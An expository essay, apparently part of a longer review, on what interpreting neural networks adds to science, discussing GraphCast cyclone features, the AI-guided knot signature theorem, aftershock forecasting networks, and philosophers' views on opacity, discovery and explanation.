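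In tests on seven cyclones that had intensified rapidly, reducing a cyclone feature to its normal level for the place and season made the predicted storms weaker. The fall in central pressure during intensification shrank by a median of 2.5 hPa for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. For control features that were active about equally often worldwide, the median reduction was below 0.1 hPa.

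The controls are weaker than they look because the control features were only about 2% as active inside the storms as the convection features, so removing them took away very little. The results show that features active in a storm matter more to it than features that are mostly inactive there. A fairer control would be another feature that is strongly active in cyclones but has a different label. Gu and Last also tried changes of the same size in random directions, but only as a control for a group of convection features.

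#### Correcting forecasts

GraphCast usually underestimates the strength of rapidly intensifying cyclones, so Gu and Last also tried amplifying the features to correct the forecasts. They measured the error in each storm's central pressure against ERA5. The table gives the median over the seven storms, first with the best amplification for each storm, chosen in hindsight, and then with an amplification chosen using only the other six.

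| Forecast | Error with hindsight (hPa) | Error without hindsight (hPa) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified GraphCast | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Vorticity feature amplified | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Average error of the other six storms added | – | 2.3 |

The convection feature helps only if one already knows how much to amplify it. Tripling its excess activation cut the error for Hurricane Michael by 75%, but more than tripled the error for Typhoon Haishen. The vorticity feature helps without hindsight, but no more than the standard statistical correction in the last row, which doesn't require looking inside the network. ERA5 also greatly underestimates how strong these storms were. Its lowest pressures are more than 40 hPa too high, so a forecast that matches it still makes the storm much too weak.

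In a forecast of Hurricane Ida, Gu and Last doubled the excess activation of three convection features and, separately, of three vorticity features. Both changes made the cyclone feature, 3243, more active, by up to 65% after 48 hours. This is the most important result for interpretation because it shows that features with three different labels can strengthen the same storm, so a stronger storm can't show which label is right for any of them. Gu and Last write that their labels describe statistical associations and don't establish what a feature represents.

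Telling whether a feature represents vorticity or tropical cyclones would require weather that has one without the other, just as the car and the van have the same kinetic energy but different momentum. Winter storms outside the tropics have strong vorticity but, unlike tropical cyclones, get their energy mainly from temperature contrasts between air masses. A vorticity feature should be active in these storms and should change them when amplified, while a tropical cyclone feature should do neither.

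#### A feature tied to the mesh

Some of GraphCast's features depend on its mesh rather than the weather. Gu and Last looked for them by rotating the weather around the globe by angles between 45 and 270 degrees and checking whether each feature moved with it. Six stayed at the same mesh nodes. MacMillan and Ouellette, who first noticed such features, had called them spurious and potentially undesirable.

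Removing one of the six features raised the error by 19% in two-day forecasts of the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa, a standard measure of the air flow. Removing a feature that covered a similar area but followed the land made almost no difference. Removing any of the other mesh features usually had a smaller effect.

Some of the damage could occur because removing the feature pushes activations outside their normal range, since a feature that is always active at the same nodes is never zero there in normal use. But the land feature is also always active in the same places, and removing it did little harm, which suggests that GraphCast does depend on the mesh feature. Gu and Last suggest that such features might help carry information between distant regions, but a first test found almost no effect. A search that began with a list of atmospheric quantities would have missed the mesh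 feature, because it matches none of them.

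## What a match is worth to science when the inside stays unknown

Finding out what a hidden layer represents takes a lot of work, and the answer may stay uncertain even after an intervention, as it has for GraphCast's cyclone feature. The philosopher Eamon Duede argued in 2023 that scientists who use networks to make discoveries often don't need the answer.

Suppose an engineer notices that a network's predicted braking distances match kinetic energy. The engineer then loads cars to different weights, drives them at different speeds, and finds that their braking distances are proportional to kinetic energy. These measurements support the rule equally well wherever the engineer got the idea.

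### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science call the process of coming up with an idea the context of discovery, and the process of giving reasons to believe it the context of justification. The distinction goes back at least to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. Duede applies it to neural networks, and the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A network's outputs can give scientists a reason to pursue one hypothesis rather than another.
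2. A hypothesis can be worth pursuing before anyone has justified it, so fairly weak evidence is enough at this stage, such as the network's accuracy on new data.
3. Scientists then justify the hypothesis by the ordinary means of their field, such as a proof or an experiment, without relying on the network.
4. What the network represents could matter to the justification only if the justification relied on the network.
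5. So whether the network represents the quantity is irrelevant to whether the hypothesis is justified.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which scientists can fail to satisfy. For example, if they test the best-matching stress quantity on the same earthquakes they used to train the network, the test isn't independent of the network.

A simple calculation makes the second premise easier to accept. Suppose exactly one of ten candidate quantities is right, and testing each takes a year. In random order, scientists need 5.5 years on average to reach the right one. If a match raises the chance that a particular candidate is right from 10% to 50%, and they test that one first, the average falls to 3.5 years. If that candidate is wrong, they lose the year spent testing it, and the average is 6 years. A quite unreliable hint can therefore still be worth following, as long as the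 later tests are good.

### A theorem about knots

Duede's best example comes from mathematics. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians study knots through invariants, quantities that have the same value for any two equivalent knots. Some invariants come from geometry and others from algebra, and *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (2021) started from the hypothesis that the two kinds had an undiscovered relationship.

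The researchers trained a network to predict a knot's signature, a whole-number algebraic invariant, from the knot's geometric invariants. The network was right for about 78% of new knots, compared with 25% for guessing, so some relationship had to exist. They then measured how strongly the network's error responded to small changes in each input. The three inputs that mattered most were the real and imaginary parts of a complex number, μ, and another number, λ. Roughly, μ describes a trip around the knot's strand and λ a trip along it.

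From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. For example, if λ is 10 and μ is 2 + i, then λ/μ is 4 − 2i and the slope is 4. They conjectured that the slope is close to twice the signature. Their first version was false, as they found by constructing knots that violated it, but they proved a corrected one:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

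Here σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, measured in hyperbolic geometry, and inj(K) is a length that is small when that space contains a very short loop. The constant c is the same for every knot with such a geometry. When the right-hand side is small, a knot with a slope of 4 must have a signature close to 2.

Anyone can check the proof without knowing that a network was involved. The theorem is true even if the network reached its 78% by a method that had nothing to do with the slope.

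Duede argues that the mathematicians were not interpreting the network when they measured which inputs mattered, because this step concerned only the inputs, whose meaning everyone already knew. They could have found the same three by trying different sets of inputs. This argument seems right. The knot case also differs somewhat from the matching method, because nobody compared the outputs with a list of known formulas. The mathematicians used the network to narrow down which quantities to consider, then came up with the formula themselves.

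### Does the argument survive the aftershock case?

Duede's other example is a network that predicts aftershocks. In Duede's account, it led seismologists to three stress quantities they had not considered relevant, which then improved the theory of aftershocks. This history is wrong, because the same team had ranked stress quantities against real aftershocks in 2017, a year before the network study appeared. The network did not introduce most of these quantities, so it's fair to ask what it added.

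A network's accuracy can give a rough upper limit on how well any formula using the same inputs could forecast, because a flexible network can learn combinations that nobody has thought of, while a ranking compares only the quantities on its list. The aftershock network forecast barely better than maximum shear or von Mises stress, which suggests that a more complicated formula for the stress change in a single cube of rock would gain little. This evidence is limited because the network wasn't given the signs of the stress changes. The study also drew attention to the quantities, and other seismologists went on to test them on more earthquakes.

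Neither contribution is the discovery that Duede describes, but Duede's general argument doesn't need this example. Its conclusion is about justification, and the aftershock case fits that conclusion quite well. Seismologists who defend or attack the stress quantities argue about aftershocks, friction and fluid pressure, and none of them has needed to know what the network's 300 hidden units do.

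The argument also implies that if the justification for a physical claim doesn't depend on the network, a match with the network's outputs can't strengthen it. Once someone has scored von Mises stress on real aftershocks, the fact that it also explains 98% of the variance in a network's outputs adds no further support. Duede treats the improved theory as already justified, partly because it is consistent with first principles. But some seismologists object to it on first principles, because the quantities it uses ignore the stress that was in the rock before the mainshock.

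### When the output is itself the claim

Scientists don't always test a network's outputs independently. In a later paper, Duede acknowledges that they often treat the outputs themselves as claims about the world, and that it's then reasonable to ask what justifies trusting the network.

AlphaFold2, for example, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and a biologist who designs a drug to fit that shape is relying on the prediction. If an experiment checks the shape, the network's internals become irrelevant. Without the experiment, the biologist can judge the prediction only by the network's record on other proteins.

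Sometimes scientists can't go back and check a network's outputs. Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* describes plans to use deep learning at the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register about 600 million collisions per second and physicists keep only about 100. They can't recover the discarded collisions. If a network does the sorting, its outputs belong to the context of discovery, yet they determine what anyone can discover. Keeping a random sample of the rejected collisions would reveal common mistakes but probably not the most interesting ones. If one rejected collision in a billion contained a new particle, a sample of a million would have about a 0.1% chance of including one.

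### Do inputs and outputs explain anything?

Creel gives two main reasons for wanting to see inside a computational system. One is to explain scientific phenomena, and the other is to detect artifacts, which are results that come from a fault in the system instead of from the world. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a system follows, structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened in a particular run, on specific hardware and data.

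Even a perfect match provides none of these, because two networks with identical outputs can follow different algorithms, as the two networks for the energy of a spring do.

Duede quotes Creel as saying that the inputs and outputs of an opaque system are not a sufficient basis for explanation, but Creel's sentence goes on to limit this to "some leading accounts of scientific explanation". On one such account, to explain something is to describe its mechanism: its parts and how they interact. If the parts of a climate simulation stand for clouds, oceans and sea ice, a scientist who can't tell what those parts do can't use the simulation to describe the mechanism. But a mechanism for aftershocks would consist of faults, rock and fluid. Creel's point therefore counts against offering the aftershock network as an explanation of aftershocks, but not against explaining them with a stress quantity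 that someone found with a network's help.

#### The link to the world

*Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) argues that opacity is not the main obstacle to understanding the world with a model. Its first example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, which isn't a neural network and which one can run with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. A coin with eight neighbours therefore stays only if at least three match it. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule lets a coin stay where most of its neighbours differ from it.

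What we can learn about segregation from Schelling's model depends on whether real people choose where to live for reasons like those in the model, not on whether he used coins or a computer, or in which order he moved the coins. Without evidence that people do choose this way, the model shows only how segregation could arise. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty" and argues that it limits what we can learn from neural networks far more than their opacity does.

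Sullivan applies this to Deep Patient, a network trained on the medical records of about 700,000 people to predict 78 illnesses, including schizophrenia. Its success shows that such records contain enough information to predict these illnesses. To explain why a particular patient became ill, researchers would need medical evidence that the patterns the network relies on are connected to the causes of the disease. Studying the network's individual weights would not supply that evidence.

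However, Sullivan concedes that understanding is quite limited when we know only a model's inputs and outputs. If all we knew about Schelling's model was that mixed boards go in and segregated boards come out, we could hardly use it to explain segregation. Sullivan thinks scientists usually know more about a network, because they know how they trained it and can test which inputs it relies on. Such tests can reveal, for example, that a classifier tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

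Researchers using the matching method start with only the inputs and outputs, and a match gives them a quantity that might connect the two. The remaining link uncertainty is whether that quantity is connected to real earthquakes, and seismologists can reduce this uncertainty only by studying earthquakes. So Sullivan and Duede give much the same advice, although Duede is discussing how scientists find hypotheses and Sullivan is discussing what they can understand.

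### Properties without a name

Duede's argument assumes that scientists can turn what they see in a network's outputs into a hypothesis. The philosopher Florian Boge doubts that they always can. Boge, Grünke and Hillerbrand (2022), in *Minds and Machines Special Issue*, summarize Boge's view as the claim that networks are "doubly opaque", meaning that it is hard to know both how they work and what they have learned.

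In tests on simulated particle collisions, deep networks that received only basic measurements did nearly as well as networks that also received quantities physicists had calculated from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had decayed. The physicists concluded that the networks had learned the information in those quantities on their own. But similar accuracy shows only that the networks didn't need the calculated quantities as inputs, and they might have used something else. The physicists already had the concept of mass, and without it they couldn't have suggested that the networks had learned that information.

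Boge is most worried about exploratory research, in which a network looks for unusual data without labels or theory to guide it. The network might pick out a set of unusual collisions by a property that physicists have no concept for. They would then have made a discovery they couldn't explain, possibly for a long time.

Matching can't help much in this situation, because every candidate is a quantity somebody already knows. A close match with a familiar quantity could even lead physicists to stop looking.

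Physicists can also use data planing to find out what a network relies on without examining its hidden layers. They reweight the data so that a chosen quantity no longer helps to separate the classes, then measure how much worse a network does. In one test with a hypothetical particle, removing the information about mass reduced the network to guessing. In a second version, where the particle interacted only with left-handed particles, the network still did somewhat better than guessing until the physicists also removed information related to the angles at which particles flew out. Data planing is more informative than a correlation because it shows which information the task requires, but it too works only for quantities that someone has thought to remove.

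### Explanation in, explanation out

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), accepts that networks are useful for discovery, but asks whether a scientist understands why there was a thunderstorm after a network they trained on weather data correctly predicts it.

Beisbart draws the requirements for understanding from several philosophical theories. There must be an explanation that is at least roughly correct. The scientist must accept it, have good reasons for accepting it, and be able to reason with it, for instance by working out what would have happened if the air had been drier.

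The only explanation that the network could supply is its own route from input to output. Written as an argument, it goes like this:

1. The temperature, pressure and so on had these values this morning.
2. The weather behaves in such a way that this network's function correctly turns morning values into evening values.
3. So there will be a thunderstorm this evening.

The argument may be sound, but its second step includes no law, cause or mechanism. Perhaps scientists could break that step into smaller ones that do, but they typically don't know whether this is possible, so they don't know whether they have an explanation. An ordinary weather simulation is different, even if its user understands little of it, because its programmers built in the equations of fluid motion.

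Beisbart considers a case in which researchers seemed to find a law inside a network. They designed the network so that certain parts stood for forces between pairs of bodies, and they built in Newton's second and third laws. After training it on the orbits of the planets, they used a program to fit a formula to part of it and recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits had no such design, and a similar search for a formula did not recover Newton's law from its predictions.

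This also makes the disagreement with Sullivan clearer. Beisbart points out that we could have excellent evidence that a network tracks the real world, and so very little link uncertainty, without knowing whether it does so through anything that would count as an explanation. A match identifies a physical quantity, but it doesn't show that the network uses that quantity to make its predictions, as Beisbart requires. If the scientist explains the thunderstorm with a quantity that has been tested separately, the explanation may be good, but it comes from the scientist's theory rather than from the network.

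Beisbart's standard is demanding because it concerns a single prediction, but running a model many times can reveal causes even when no one knows how the model works inside. For example, researchers trained a machine-learning model on past temperatures and the factors that heat or cool the planet. The model reproduced the observed global warming only when they included the human factors, which suggests that human activity is part of the cause.

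This method works only if the input being changed isn't a proxy for something else. Suppose a network predicts braking distance from inputs that include the type of tyre but not whether the road is icy, and most drivers in the data use winter tyres when the roads are icy. The network will predict longer distances for winter tyres. Someone who compared its predictions for winter and other tyres would attribute the effect of the ice to the tyres. Avoiding this mistake takes knowledge of roads, and inspecting the hidden layers would not reveal the mistake.

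### When the hidden layers matter

Scientists don't need to understand a network's hidden layers to choose a hypothesis, test it, or replace the network with a simpler formula on familiar inputs, but they do for other purposes.

#### Unfamiliar inputs

Freeborn warns that networks can fail badly outside the range of their training data, and points out that a ReLU network's function, however complicated the network, consists of flat pieces joined at their edges. This makes the failure easy to see. For example, a network that outputs ReLU(v) + 2 ReLU(v − 1) + 2 ReLU(v − 2) closely follows the square of a speed v between 0 and 3, but at a speed of 10, v² is 100 and the network gives 44. The error follows from the weights, because the last bend is at 2 and beyond it the output rises by only 5 for every unit of speed, however fast v² grows.

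One could also find the error by running the network at a speed of 10 and comparing the result with the formula. But that requires knowing the right answer, and scientists often use networks because they don't know it. Unlike a match at low speeds, evidence from the hidden layers that a network calculates a square is a reason to trust it at speeds nobody has measured.

#### Faults

Researchers can catch many of a network's faults from outside, by testing it on new data or changing its inputs, as with the wolves and the snow. Looking inside helps most when there is nothing to check the output against, which Creel says is common in computational science. It can also reveal things nobody would have thought to test for, such as the features in GraphCast that follow its mesh instead of the weather.

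#### Claims about what the network discovered

The claim that von Mises stress forecasts aftershocks is about earthquakes, but the claim that the network discovered this is partly about the network, so Duede's argument doesn't cover it. Supporting the second claim requires evidence that the hidden layers carry the quantity, that the network uses it, and that nobody built it into the design. Boge and colleagues report a similar point by the philosopher Nardi Lam about a classifier that labels a picture "spider". Lam thinks we should find out whether the classifier uses the number of legs to decide before we say it chose the label because the animal has eight. Researchers can read every activation, so Lam sees no reason to settle for statistics about the outputs.

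By this standard, the mathematicians get the credit for the knot theorem. They learned from the network that a relationship existed and where to look for it, but nobody has shown that the network calculates the natural slope.
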